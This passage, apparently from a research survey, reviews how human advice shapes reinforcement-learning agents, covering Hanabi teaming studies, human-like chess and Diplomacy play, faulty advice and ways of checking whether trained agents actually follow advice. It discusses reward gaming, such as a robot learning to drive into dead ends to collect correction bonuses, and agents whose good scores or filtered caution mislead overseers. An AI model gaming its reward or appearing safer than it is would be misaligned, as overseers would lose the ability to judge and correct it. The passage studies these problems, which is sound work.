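During training, Other-Play and Any-Play, another agent with low ratings, had the auxiliary task of predicting whether each of their own cards was playable, safe to discard or neither. This task can help programs cooperate with each other. In scores that Siu and colleagues collected from earlier work, adding it to SAD raised the average with unfamiliar programs from 3.0 to 21.1. But the improved agent averaged only 9.2 with people. Pairs of people average 17 on one online platform, according to *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021).

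The low ratings don't show that auxiliary prediction makes an agent harder to understand, because participants never played with versions of Other-Play or Any-Play that lacked the predictor. These agents also differed from the popular ones in other ways.

In the 2025 experiment, with an agent that moved at random excluded, the correlation between the team's score and its teamwork rating was only 0.20, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlation between the variety of an agent's actions and the rating was 0.30. Varied behaviour is usually harder to forecast, so people may like an agent more even if it is less predictable. Siu and colleagues note that in other tasks, such as manufacturing, people might want a partner that repeats the same actions.

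Obvious blunders seemed to matter a lot. Participants could press a button whenever their partner made a questionable move. When they pressed it after the agent had played a card, 43% of the time the information the agent already had showed that the card was unplayable. Other-Play and Any-Play made this mistake more often than the other agents, but only on about 1.2% of their turns.

### Liking, understanding and predicting

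In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026) asked about predictability separately. In their study, 94 students played two games of Hanabi with each of three partners: another person, a rule-based agent derived from human play, and a learned agent. The students then rated statements about each partner from 1 (completely disagree) to 6 (completely agree).

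| Statement about the partner | Person | Rule-based agent | Learned agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its reactions in different situations were predictable | 3.7 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| It made clear what it wanted to achieve | 3.8 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| It was dependable | 4.4 | 4.0 | 2.1 |
| Average of the whole scale | 4.1 | 3.7 | 2.4 |

The students rated the rule-based agent just as predictable as a person, even though they found people slightly more cooperative overall. They learned whether each partner was a person or a program before giving their ratings. This may have affected the comparison between people and programs, but it wouldn't explain the large gap between the two programs.

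Weaker play might explain that gap. The learned agent had trained only with the rule-based one, and Canaan, Gao and colleagues (2020) found in *Behavioral Evaluation of Hanabi Rainbow DQN Agents and Rule-Based Agents* that agents of this type usually play well only with partners they know from training, although one training partner led to a much more general policy. The learned agent had also received human knowledge indirectly, since its training partner's rules came from human play, but this evidently wasn't enough to make it seem predictable.

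The three Hanabi studies measured different things. The 2021 result is mainly about preference, and the survey's "predictability" questions were about whether the agent was reliable. A partner who always throws away the most useful card is unreliable but easy to predict. The 2025 rating combines trust, perceived understanding and perceived predictability, so a high total doesn't show which of these an agent did well on. The 2026 study has separate ratings for each, but they still measure only how predictable a partner seemed.

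None of the studies tested whether players could predict their partner's next move. Such a test would be easy to add because two-player Hanabi has only 20 possible actions and the game could pause before each turn. It would also be useful because Towers and colleagues found that people were often overconfident about the goals of a Ms. Pac-Man agent.

### Staying close to human play

An agent might be easier to predict if it does what a person would do. One way to achieve this is to train a network to imitate human players and then penalise the agent for departing from it. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, did this for several games. In Diplomacy, for instance, their agent maximises

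$$\text{expected reward} - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \tau)$$

where π is the agent's policy, τ is the policy learned from people, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the agent's probabilities depart from the human ones. The weight λ sets how much human-likeness counts. For a single decision with known action values, the best policy under this formula is

$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$$

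This is policy shaping again, with human habits in the role of the advisor.

Suppose human drivers in the warehouse go right first on 90% of trips to the loading bay, to stay one column further from the stairwell, and go up first on the rest. The detour to the right takes 12 moves instead of 10, so going right is worth 3.14 and going up is worth 3.87. The robot goes right 81% of the time with λ at 1, but less than 1% of the time with λ at 0.1. If both moves were worth the same, the robot would go right 90% of the time at any λ, like the drivers.

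In chess and Go, Jacob and colleagues combined imitation networks with a search that looks ahead at possible continuations. The search stays close to the human policy in a similar way. The table shows how often each program's first choice matched the human player's move, using the best search setting.

| Human players | Imitation alone | Imitation with search |
|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated about 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% |
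| Chess, rated about 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% |
| Chess, rated about 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% |
| Go, professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% |

The search improved the match with human moves only a little, but it made the programs much stronger. Some settings won more than 90% of games against the imitation network alone and still matched human moves slightly better than it did. In a version of Diplomacy without messages between players, an agent with λ set to 0.1 matched human moves about as well as pure imitation and scored 1.4 times as much.

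These figures measure how well programs predict people, not how well people predict programs. The two would be closely related if observers predicted an agent's moves by asking what they would do in its place. Even then, an observer at the right level would be wrong about nearly half of the moves, because human players often disagree with each other. Observers may do better after watching a particular agent for a while, or worse if they expect a computer to play strangely.

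The Hanabi experiments could have tested whether human guidance makes an agent easier to understand, but the agents trained on human games weren't publicly available. Siu and colleagues note that one of these agents had some of the best reported results of any agent playing with human partners.

### Moves that a weaker player can follow up

Chess players often copy a move that a strong program recommends and then don't know how to continue. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) therefore call a move interpretable if a weaker player can find an effective way to follow it up. A warehouse robot would meet a similar standard if a worker could take over the controls halfway through any trip and finish it safely.

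The tests used two kinds of team chess. In the tag-team version, a coin toss before each move decides whether the team's strong or weak member plays it. In "hand and brain", the strong member names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weak member chooses the move. The weak member was always Maia 1100, a program that imitates players at about the 20th percentile of an online chess site.

Three kinds of agent designed for such partners beat Leela, a superhuman chess program, when each had a copy of Maia as its teammate. In the tag-team version, the best agent looked two moves ahead, allowing for either teammate making them, and won 66% of the points. In hand and brain, the best agent was Maia with added search, which won 60%. In ordinary chess against Leela, these two agents won only 14% and 0.5% of the points, respectively.

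Weakness alone doesn't explain these results, because a second copy of Maia without search didn't do well as the strong team member. In the tag-team games, the best agent lost 1.37 percentage points of winning chances per move, slightly more than Leela's 1.16. But its weak partner lost only 3.37 points per move, while Leela's weak partner lost 4.21.

Some of this difference came from the agent leading the *opposing* weak player into mistakes, which doesn't make its moves easier to understand. The weak players were also programs, and the best tag-team agent had an exact model of them, whereas a human partner would be harder to model. Even a person who can follow up a move well may not have predicted it or know the reason for it.

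### Familiar, or just competent?

Guidance could make an agent easier to understand by steering it towards conventions people already know. Or it could do so by making the agent better at its task, because people can usually think of a reason for a good move but rarely for a bad one.

Differences in how well the agents performed could explain several of the results. The agent that trainers found more transparent also performed better, the learned partner in the 2026 study may have played badly, and Hanabi players reacted strongly to visible blunders. If performance is the whole explanation, an agent that learns to perform equally well without human help should be just as easy to understand.

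But in the 2021 study, people preferred SmartBot even though neither partner led to significantly better scores. In 2025, team scores correlated only weakly with ratings. In team chess, agents that lost badly to Leela were still better partners. Something other than general competence must affect how people rate a partner and how well a weaker player can work with it.

Familiar conventions may make an agent easier to understand, and SmartBot has them. But off-belief learning produced agents that people liked without copying human conventions. It prevents agents from developing private codes, which may help people as much as teaching the agents human conventions would. People can easily understand a hint whose meaning comes only from the rules of the game, even if no person would have chosen to give it.

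The ideal experiment could separate these explanations by comparing two types of situation. In the top row, only "left" leads straight to the loading bay, so anyone who knows the goal can predict a competent robot's move. At the start, "left" and "up" are equally good, so knowing that the robot is competent doesn't help an observer predict which it will choose. If advised robots are easier to predict at the start as well, they must have picked up a habit that people know or can quickly learn.

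### What remains when the advice fades

Letting advice fade protects the final policy from bad advice, but it also limits how much good advice can help an observer understand the agent. Krening and Feigh warn that an agent may follow its teacher at first but end up with a policy that only maximises reward and makes no sense to the teacher. They had also found that people became more frustrated when an agent followed advice only some of the time, because it seemed to ignore them.

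Suppose the supervisor teaches the robot the 12-move detour around the stairwell. While the advice still affects the robot's choices, everyone who knows about the detour can predict its route. Once the advice has faded and the robot has tried both routes often enough, it will prefer going up, because that route has a value of 3.87, compared with 3.14 for the detour. The advice has shortened the robot's training, but workers who expect the detour will now predict the wrong route.

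The result is different if the supervisor teaches one of the 10-move routes, such as left along the bottom row and then up. The robot practises this route first, so its estimates for the route rise early. The estimates for other 10-move routes can catch up but should not exceed them, as long as each move always has the same result and all estimates start at zero. The robot may therefore keep the taught route even after the advice has gone. Fading advice can also affect the robot's final behaviour if training stops before the robot has properly explored the alternatives.

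Jacob and colleagues tested two Diplomacy agents that had learned by playing against themselves. One started from scratch and matched 29.1% of human moves. The other started from a policy learned from human games and matched 37.8%. The second agent may have retained some of what it learned from human games, although the agents' training also differed in other ways. Jacob and colleagues considered both agents poor at predicting people's moves.

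To keep the robot on the 12-move detour, the supervisor needs a permanent influence, such as a stored instruction, an action mask or a penalty for departing from human habits. The robot then earns less reward on every trip because it stays on a route that the workers know.

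## What happens when the expert is wrong?

A stored instruction or a permanent action mask preserves the expert's mistakes along with their knowledge. A rule can be right in general but wrong in a few states, a correction can be late or clumsy, and sound advice can be meant for a different goal. Even someone who understands the task perfectly can write that knowledge down badly.

### How accurate does advice have to be?

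Suppose that following the supervisor's advice gains the warehouse robot 1 when the advice is right and costs it 4 when the advice is wrong, compared with the move it would have made by itself. If the advice is right with probability $p$, following it gains on average

$$p \times 1 - (1-p) \times 4 = 5p - 4$$

Suppose a supervisor's advice is right with probability $p$, and that right advice gains the robot 1 while wrong advice loses it 4. The expected gain per piece of advice is $p - 4(1-p)$, which is positive only if $p$ is above 0.8. A supervisor who is right 90% of the time gains the robot 0.5 per piece of advice on average, while one who is right 70% of the time loses it 0.5. In general, if right advice gains $g$ and wrong advice loses $c$, the break-even accuracy is $c/(g+c)$.

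The supervisor has to be right more often as the robot learns, because a trained robot would usually have made the right move anyway and so gains less from good advice. If the gain falls to 0.25 and the loss from bad advice stays at 4, the supervisor has to be right 94% of the time.

Mesto and Cruz (2025), in *Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning*, found a lower threshold in a ten-by-ten grid, where a student followed any advice it received and wrong advice always named the worst move. Teachers helped substantially when they were right at least 60% of the time and available at least 60% of the time, but not below those levels. On open floor, the best move brings the student one square closer and the worst takes it one square away, so good advice gains about as much as bad advice loses, and the break-even accuracy is about 50%. It would be higher in a grid with a stairwell. Mesto and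 Cruz tested accuracy only in steps of 20 points, so their results fit a threshold anywhere between 40% and 60%.

### A good rule in the wrong place

*Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (Golivand, Shindo and colleagues, 2025) tested advice in the Atari game Kangaroo, where a mother kangaroo climbs ladders to reach her baby. With the enemies removed, an agent could learn a nearly optimal policy by itself. The researchers then added a seemingly harmless rule, "whenever you are on a ladder, go up", by raising the action value of going up. The agent got stuck in a loop, climbing down ladders so that it could climb up again.

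The method normally sets the value of an advised action at least a small margin δ above that of the best alternative. If the ladder rule worked the same way, the loop could arise as follows. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and there is no real reward nearby. Going down leads to another spot on the ladder, so it is worth 0.9 times the value of going up from there. But going up must be worth δ more than going down, which in turn raises the value of going down. If $U$ is the value of going up, the two values settle when $U = 0.9U + \delta$, so $U = 10\delta$. Stepping back onto the ladder from the platform at the top then looks worth 9δ, so a margin meant to settle one choice makes the whole ladder attractive.

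Golivand and colleagues judged the trained agents by counting how many rules they obeyed from a short list written by GPT-5. Without enemies, agents obeyed all three rules if they had the ladder rule alone, extra reward alone, or no help, but only two if they had both the ladder rule and extra reward. The list evidently doesn't capture some of the damage, since agents with the ladder rule alone got a perfect score even though the researchers blame that rule for the loop. With a dangerous monkey in the game, all four kinds of agent obeyed only one rule out of four.

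The agent could then ask for advice where it was uncertain. After each round of training, it played test games and calculated the entropy of its action probabilities in each state. This entropy is high when no action is clearly favoured. The agent asked the expert about the state with the highest entropy, up to three times in total. With this advice, it obeyed three of the four rules when the monkey was present, or all four if the expert also named the facts that justified each answer.

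This experiment shows that three well-placed answers can help an agent more than one blanket rule, but the expert's answers were good, so it doesn't show that asking protects an agent from bad ones. As with other methods based on uncertainty, an agent that confidently climbs up and down a ladder won't ask. Naming the relevant facts also turns an answer back into a general rule. "If oxygen is low, go up" worked well in the submarine game Seaquest because, unlike the ladder rule, it holds in nearly every state it covers.

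### Corrections that are late or clumsy

Correct feedback can teach the wrong lesson if it arrives late. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) reports a typical delay of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. Suppose the warehouse robot makes two moves per second, turns towards the stairwell and immediately turns away again. The supervisor's "no!" may arrive just after the second turn and teach the robot not to turn away.

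*DQN-TAMER* (Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2018) found, using simulated observers, that human feedback could make learning worse if the agent treated it as immediate. Its agent instead applies each piece of feedback to several recent moves. Another solution is to assume a fixed delay for all feedback, but someone has to set that delay for each task and trainer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) used a delay of just over a second, compared with 0.2 seconds in earlier work.

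People who take over the controls make other mistakes. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) asked eight people with experience of steering robots to supervise a simulated arm as it learned three tasks. They judged the corrections using the action values of a separate reference policy trained for each task. By this standard, the human's action was better than the robot's in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the operator. At 51.8%, following the human helps on average only if a bad correction does less than about 1.07 times as much harm as a good one does good. At 69.9%, the limit is 2.3 times.

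Teegavarapu and colleagues also estimated how long the arm would need to finish after each human action, compared with the best action. The ratio averaged 3.16 for corrections and 1.91 for ordinary demonstrations. If the best action would leave the arm 10 steps from success, a ratio of 3.16 means the human's action would leave it about 32 steps away. In 30.1% of takeovers, the arm ended up further from success than when the person stepped in. Some of these corrections may be better than they look, because a task can have several good solutions. A person who grasps an object from the left may score badly against a reference policy that learned to grasp it from the right.

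People tended to step in after progress had stalled or reversed over several steps. The robot's action just before a takeover was about as good as its actions at other times, so a method that attributes the takeover to that one action will often pick the wrong one. Stalled progress is only a rough guide to when people will intervene. A model based on it predicted 61% of the real interventions in new data, but only 17.5% of the interventions it predicted happened.

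The method, also called Q-OIL, uses corrections as soft guidance by adding a small bonus to the reward for each human action. This encourages the robot to try similar actions without requiring it to copy them. To keep the bonus from spreading, the robot learns two sets of action values. The task values $Q_{\text{task}}$ come from the ordinary reward alone. The optimistic values, which guide the policy, learn towards

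$$r + b + \gamma\,Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')$$

where $b$ is the bonus, which is zero unless a person was in control, and $a'$ is the policy's next action.

Suppose the warehouse robot drives into a dead end and the supervisor steers it out. The supervisor's move has a task value of 3 and earns a bonus of 1, so its optimistic value is 4. With a single set of values and a discount factor of 0.9, driving into the dead end would be worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. The robot would prefer this to an open route worth 3, so it would learn to get stuck and wait for help. With two sets, driving into the dead end is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, so the robot takes the open route. In simulation, performance with separate values stayed stable as the bonus rose from 0.01 to 0.5, but without them it fell as the bonus grew.

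The robot also imitates the corrections slightly. Without the bonus, Q-OIL is identical to a method that combines this imitation with ordinary reinforcement learning, so comparing the two shows the bonus's effect. On a real two-armed robot, Q-OIL put a bottle into a backpack pocket in 15 of 30 trials, while the method without the bonus never did. Q-OIL poured coffee beans in 7 of 10 trials, compared with 3 of 10, a difference that could be due to chance. In both tasks, people also controlled the robot for less of its training with Q-OIL.

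Teegavarapu and colleagues argue that the bonus for human corrections fades automatically because people intervene less as the robot improves. But it fades only if the robot's own experience comes to outweigh the stored corrections in similar situations. Q-OIL also succeeded less when the simulated correctors were of lower quality, though the other methods' success fell more.

### Good advice for a different goal

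A teacher can give good advice for the wrong goal, as when a supervisor wrongly thinks a robot is going to the charging dock and directs it there. The search-and-rescue students described earlier could reject some unsuitable advice because they saw rubble that the teacher's reasons didn't mention. Students have no similar sign that the teacher has misunderstood their goal unless the teacher states which goal the advice is for.

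Mesto and Cruz simulated this kind of mistake by shifting the goal the teachers had in mind by a random distance. The student reached its real goal in 66% of episodes with no shift, 77% with a typical shift of one square in each direction, and 41% with three squares. They suggest that slightly wrong advice helped because it made the student explore more. But in another part of the study, the student succeeded in 85% of episodes when perfect teachers were always available, so slightly wrong advice doesn't seem better than good teaching.

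In another experiment, a student chose among five teachers, all trained to reach the same corner of the grid but with different rewards. The student chose the teacher with the lowest reward, which the paper calls conservative, 93.16% of the time, and the one with the highest reward for reaching the goal only 1.49% of the time.

| Teacher | Reward for reaching the goal | Reward for each other step |
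|---|---|---|
| High reward | 100 | −0.1 |
| Low penalty | 10 | −0.01 |
| Balanced | 10 | −0.1 |
| High penalty | 10 | −1 |
| Conservative | 5 | −0.05 |

Mesto and Cruz's experiment doesn't support their broad conclusion that learning agents prefer consistent, cautious advisers to those that offer higher rewards. They programmed the student to pick the teacher with the highest total reward so far, so it didn't learn how to choose. Under this rule, a teacher that gets ahead early can stay ahead simply because the student keeps choosing it.

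They attribute the result to early failures, when teachers with small step penalties lose the least. But the low-penalty teacher loses even less per step than the conservative one and earns twice as much at the goal, so by this reasoning it should have won. The conservative teacher's rewards in the table are also exactly half those of the balanced teacher. Halving every reward doesn't change which policy is best, so these rewards give the conservative teacher no reason to be more cautious.

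The teachers also started training from different squares and explored to different degrees, which may have made some of them better advisers. All 1,250 runs used the same small grid and a student that stored its values in a table. This selection rule usually settled on one particular teacher, but the runs don't establish why.

### Policies written by a language model

A language model can write an entire policy in minutes, but the policy may contain mistakes. Kadkol and Wong (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations*, had Claude Sonnet 5.5 write rules for agents in small grid worlds. The agents could see only a seven-by-seven area in front of them. When a policy failed, the researchers described the problem and asked for a new version. The simplest task needed no corrections, and the longest needed about six.

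Some of the faulty policies made the agent oscillate between the same few actions, and others made it walk in a loop through the room. Fixed rules without memory can't escape such a loop, because the same view always leads to the same action.

To test how long the damage lasted, Kadkol and Wong wrote a bad, a good and a best policy for each of three tasks, matching the range of quality they had seen from the language model. A learning agent trained on the successful runs of one policy and then followed that policy for some of its exploratory moves. When the task was to reach a goal square or unlock a door, agents reached similar scores within a million steps, whichever policy they used.

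The bad policy did lasting damage in a task where the agent had to fetch a key, unlock a door, drop the key and pick up a box in the next room. The agent earned almost nothing for half a million steps and then levelled off at a score of about 0.1. Agents with the other two policies started at 0.3 to 0.4 and kept improving. The bad policy didn't check whether the agent was already carrying the key, so it couldn't put the steps in the right order. Random exploration may open a single door by luck, but it will rarely complete the whole sequence.

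The effect of a faulty policy also depends on what the agent learns from it. In a further test on the same task, Kadkol and Wong took a working policy and replaced one or two of its eight skills with random actions. Agents trained on the policy's actions started well, fell to almost zero after 0.5 to 1 million steps, and then partly recovered. Other agents learned only how promising each state was and began with the same value for every action in a given state. When one skill was faulty, most of these agents reached about 0.9 within half a million steps. Even damaged advice was far better than none, since agents without advice stayed near zero.

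Starting from state values is close to potential-based shaping, which also amounts to giving states better starting values. The values from a flawed policy can still be higher for holding the key than for not holding it, even if the policy's next move is wrong. But random actions are a fairly mild fault, because an agent that presses buttons at random beside a door will eventually open it, whereas one that walks in a loop never will. Kadkol and Wong didn't test whether starting from state values also works with policies that loop.

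### Correct knowledge, badly encoded

A person can also understand a task well and still write code that makes the agent worse. Rosenfeld, Cohen and colleagues (2018), in *Leveraging human knowledge in tabular reinforcement learning*, studied 32 computer science students, half of whom worked on Pursuit, where two predators chase prey on a grid. The other half worked on the video game Super Mario. Each student built three agents, with 45 minutes for each:

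- one that treats groups of states as the same state (abstraction)
- one that also applies each experience to similar situations, but more weakly
- one that receives extra reward

The researchers combined each student's similarity and reward code into a fourth agent, for a total of 128 agents. They called an agent flawed if it did no better than one with no added knowledge, either during training or at the end.

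In Pursuit, 9 of the 64 agents were flawed, and did 4 to 120 times worse than the agent without help. In Mario, 34 of the 48 agents that students wrote were flawed, although the students rated their understanding of the task at 9.5 out of 10. Rewarding predators for approaching their prey worked very well, but rewarding Mario for moving right, towards the princess he has to rescue, didn't work because he also has to avoid enemies and gaps.

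Rosenfeld and colleagues blame the time limit, since each test in Mario took up to half a minute. But an experienced programmer who built successful Mario agents with no time limit reported that his reward functions got worse the longer he worked on them. His best was the first or second he tried.

Some encoding mistakes are also harder to unlearn than others. In a separate experiment with a simple football game, 13 of 16 agents that used similarity ended up at least as good as the agent without help, but none of the 16 that used abstraction did. If the programmer merges two states that need different actions, the agent has only one set of values for both and can't learn to tell them apart. These agents all stored their values in tables, so the error rates may not carry over to deep networks, but a deep network has the same problem if its inputs leave out a necessary fact.

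### What each remedy needs to know

The usual remedies for bad advice all need some information in advance, and each can miss certain mistakes.

| Remedy | What it needs in advance | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Let the advice fade | How long the advice will be useful | Harm before it fades |
| Weight it by confidence | A way to judge the adviser's reliability | Mistakes by an adviser who seems reliable |
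| Ask selectively | A good measure of the agent's uncertainty | The agent's confident mistakes, and wrong answers |
| Reject advice whose reasons don't fit | Inputs that reveal the mismatch | Differences the agent can't sense |
| Reject advice that conflicts with the result | A trustworthy test of success | Harm before the result is known |

Fading out the advice is the simplest remedy, but someone has to choose the schedule, and, as with PIES, a suitable schedule depends on how good the advice is. Fading also can't undo harm already done, such as a fall down the stairs, or separate two states that a programmer has merged.

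Advisers can report their own confidence, as in the frozen-lake experiments by Dagenais and David, but then they have to know when they are likely to be wrong. In *Learning to Trust*, Asmar and Kochenderfer (2025) have the agent estimate the adviser's reliability from the advice itself. They assume that an adviser recommends action $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda Q(s,a)}$, where λ is the adviser's quality. At λ = 0, the adviser chooses at random. If three actions are worth 5, 4 and 3, an adviser with λ = 1 recommends them with probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

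If the agent initially thinks these two kinds of adviser are equally likely, a recommendation of the best action raises the probability that its adviser is the better kind from 0.5 to 0.67, and a recommendation of the worst action lowers it to 0.21. In a game of chasing a hidden opponent, an agent without advice scored −10.7, and one that always obeyed a poor adviser scored −13.7. An agent that estimated the adviser's reliability scored −8.0, so even poor advice was useful when the agent gave it the right weight.

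When the agent had to ask for each suggestion, it soon stopped consulting an adviser who answered at random, asking only 0.33 times per game. An agent that wrongly assumed this adviser was good asked about 22 times and scored −15.0. But the method needs action values before the advice begins. The agents in these simulations already knew the rules of the game and lacked only facts such as the opponent's position. A robot that is just starting to learn has no such values, so it can't use them to judge its supervisor.

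Bad advice can be detected by comparing it with the final result. *When Teacher Guidance Misleads* (2026) does this for language models that learn from a stronger model. The method adds up the teacher's guidance over a whole answer and discards the answer if the total favours a wrong solution or opposes a correct one. This works for tasks where a program can check the answer. A warehouse robot could use a similar test on complete trips, but only after it had reached its bay or fallen down the stairs.

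## When does a guided agent mislead the people who watch it?

An agent's good results don't show that it followed the advice it was given, though bad results can expose bad advice. A robot that reaches the loading bay on every trip may have used the supervisor's instructions, ignored them, or learned to do the opposite. Advice conformance is the degree to which a trained agent acts on, or values, what people advised. *Advice Conformance Verification by Reinforcement Learning agents for Human-in-the-Loop* (Verma, Kharkwal and Kambhampati, 2022) studies a case where the agent did well and an observer could easily have misjudged its conformance.

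### A good score despite the advice

The agent had to learn to make a simulated humanoid walk. A person advised it by choosing the posture they preferred in pairs of snapshots. In the bad-advice case, the person wanted the humanoid to stand straight, which the task does not reward. The trained agent still scored close to the optimum. Someone who saw only the score could conclude that the humanoid had learned to stand straight and that the advice had helped.

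The training method makes a good score likely whatever the advice. It comes from Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, and trains the agent on the shaped reward

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) + z(s,a)\,f(s,a)$$

where $r$ is the task's own reward, $f$ is the reward derived from the advice, and $z$ is a weight that the program learns. The policy learns to maximise this sum, while a second process adjusts the weights so that the policy earns more of the task's own reward. A weight of zero cancels the advice, and a negative weight reverses it. Hu and colleagues found that their agents could ignore harmful shaping rewards and sometimes even turn them into useful ones. But if an agent succeeds equally often whether or not it follows the advice, its success is no evidence that it did.

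Some explanation methods rely on the same mistaken assumption. *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Retzlaff, Das and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2017 method that explains an agent's future behaviour in its trainer's own words. It chooses the words by assuming that a higher reward means the agent followed the advice correctly. The method would therefore treat the humanoid's high score as a sign that it was standing straight.

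### Comparing two preference trees

Verma and colleagues use two diagrams, called preference trees, to check conformance. The first records the person's choices between snapshots as a knockout tournament. For example, if the person prefers A to B and C to D, and then A to C, the tree lists each snapshot once, with A at the top, B and C below A, and D below C.

The program also turns this tree into the advice reward. Snapshots that never won get a fixed penalty, say −1. A snapshot that won gets the average value of those directly below it, plus a bonus for each round it lasted beyond them. With a bonus of 1 per round, C gets 0 and A gets 1. Other postures get values based on how similar they are to the snapshots.

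The second tree starts from the same pairs, but the winner of each pair is the option with the higher shaped reward for the agent. Suppose standing straight earns 1 from the task and 2 from the advice, while bending earns 2 from the task and nothing from the advice. If the advice has a weight of 1, standing wins by 3 to 2. If the weight falls below 0.5, bending wins and the second tree no longer matches the first.

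This is roughly what happened to the humanoid. Its tree ranked bent postures above straight ones, so the agent had rejected the advice, although its score did not show this. In the good-advice case, the two trees matched, but this was an easy test because the advice reward was identical to the task reward. The shaped reward was therefore $(1+z)\,r$, which ranks postures in the same order as $r$ for any constant weight $z$ above −1.

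Verma and colleagues showed the two trees from the bad-advice case to 20 people, who all saw that the trees represented different preferences. The researchers then told them that the first tree represented a preference for a straight posture and asked whether the second represented a preference for a bent one. Seventeen people (85%) said yes, which is well above chance, but the question was leading. The paper reports no test with a matching pair of trees, so the study doesn't show whether people would recognise an agent that had followed the advice.

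### What the trees leave out

A knockout tournament makes only some of the possible comparisons, so one disagreement can change a tree a lot. If a person ranks the snapshots A, B, C, D and the agent's reward ranks them B, A, C, D, then A loses to B in the first round and drops from the top of the tree to the bottom, even though the reward ranks it second.

A tree also shows the order of the rewards but not their size. Suppose the supervisor advises the warehouse robot to prefer squares far from the stairwell, and training reduces the weight on this advice to 0.001. Most squares earn no task reward, so the advice still determines nearly every comparison, and the robot's tree looks almost exactly like the supervisor's. But a bonus that small will never make the robot take a 12-move detour instead of a 10-move route.

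More fundamentally, both trees describe rewards, not the policy. An agent may pass through a poorly rewarded posture to reach a better one, or may have learned to maximise its reward only imperfectly. Verma and colleagues don't report how often the humanoid stood straight while it walked, which would have tested its behaviour directly. They also tested only one environment and one way of using advice.

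A newer measure compares whole trips instead of single states. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, have a person rank pairs of trips and count how often the total reward gives the same ranking. Without ties, their trajectory alignment coefficient is

$$\frac{P-Q}{P+Q}$$

where $P$ is the number of pairs on which the two rankings agree and $Q$ the number on which they disagree. If the supervisor compares ten pairs of robot trips and the reward agrees on eight, the coefficient is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Complete agreement gives 1 and complete disagreement gives −1. Potential-based shaping doesn't affect the coefficient as long as the trips start from the same states.

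In a study with 11 reinforcement-learning practitioners, using the coefficient raised their success rate at picking reward functions that trained good agents by 41%. A follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), extended the idea to learning rewards. For that paper, an expert compared 148 pairs of spacecraft landings. Some pairs were both failures, and the expert ranked a quick crash above one that first wasted fuel on hovering. The coefficient solves the problem of comparing isolated snapshots, but it evaluates the reward, not what the agent learned from it.

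### Caution that belongs to the filter

An observer can also misjudge which part of a system causes its behaviour. If the warehouse robot has driven past the stairwell a thousand times without falling in, a worker will probably call it careful, even though an action mask or another safety filter may have stopped it every time.

This is especially hard to see when the filter adjusts actions smoothly. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, used a filter based on a control barrier function, which measures how far the agent is from danger. If $h$ is this distance, the filter requires that

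$$\text{speed towards the danger} \le \alpha h$$

and otherwise changes the agent's intended velocity as little as possible to satisfy the limit. With α at 0.5 per second, a robot one metre from the stairwell may approach it at up to 0.5 metres per second. At 20 centimetres, the limit is 0.1. Even if the policy demands full speed the whole way, the worker sees a robot that slows down gently near the stairs.

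Yang and colleagues trained agents to reach a goal among obstacles. Some trained with the filter, some with a safety reward that penalised moves the filter would correct, and some with both. The table shows how often they succeeded in 1,000 random test environments.

| Safety measures during training | Tested with the filter | Tested without it |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 51.4% |
| Filter | 98.8% | 38.7% |
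| Safety reward | – | 91.9% |
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |

The agent trained with only the filter looks just as safe as the one trained with both the filter and the safety reward, as long as the filter is on. When the filter is removed, it does worse than an agent that had no safety measures. Agents evidently learned most of their caution from the safety reward, since those trained with it alone did almost as well as those trained with both.

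An engineer can therefore check this by running the agent without its filter, in a simulator or with yellow tape in place of the real stairwell. Another way is to leave the filter on and log every action it changes. The log may be empty only because the robot never went near the stairs, so the engineer should also start it on the squares beside them. Langlois and Everitt (2021) showed in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* that learning algorithms differ in how they adapt to having their actions overridden, so each trained agent needs its own check.

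An agent that fails this check isn't necessarily badly designed. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that an agent can leave safety entirely to a filter and still learn the best safe behaviour, if the filter prevents every violation, restricts the agent no more than necessary, and stays in place after training. Real filters may not meet these conditions. In *FAITH* (2026), a robot-control method that also keeps safety out of the task reward, the filter is a learned approximation, so the paper's safety proof doesn't cover the finished controller. A worker who thinks the robot is careful may trust it in places the filter doesn't cover, such as beside a newly opened loading pit.

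### Rules that the robot no longer follows

A supervisor who wrote the robot's starting rules may assume that it still follows them. Suppose a card on the warehouse wall shows the rule from the earlier example, "in the top row, go left; otherwise, go up", but after training the robot turns left one row early. Neither its success nor its travel time reveals the change.

People can check the card against the robot's actions in states that were not used to write the rules or train the robot. The warehouse grid is small enough to check completely. With the trained weights from that example, the robot breaks the rule on seven squares, five in the sixth row and two in the fifth. Its usual trip crosses only one of them, so watching that trip repeatedly would not reveal the other six.

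A robot that steers by camera can't be checked in every situation. If it breaks the rule in 5% of situations, a test of 20 random ones has a 36% chance of missing the problem (0.95²⁰), and a test of 60 has a 5% chance. Random tests can also miss rare but dangerous situations, so the engineer should include some near the stairwell.

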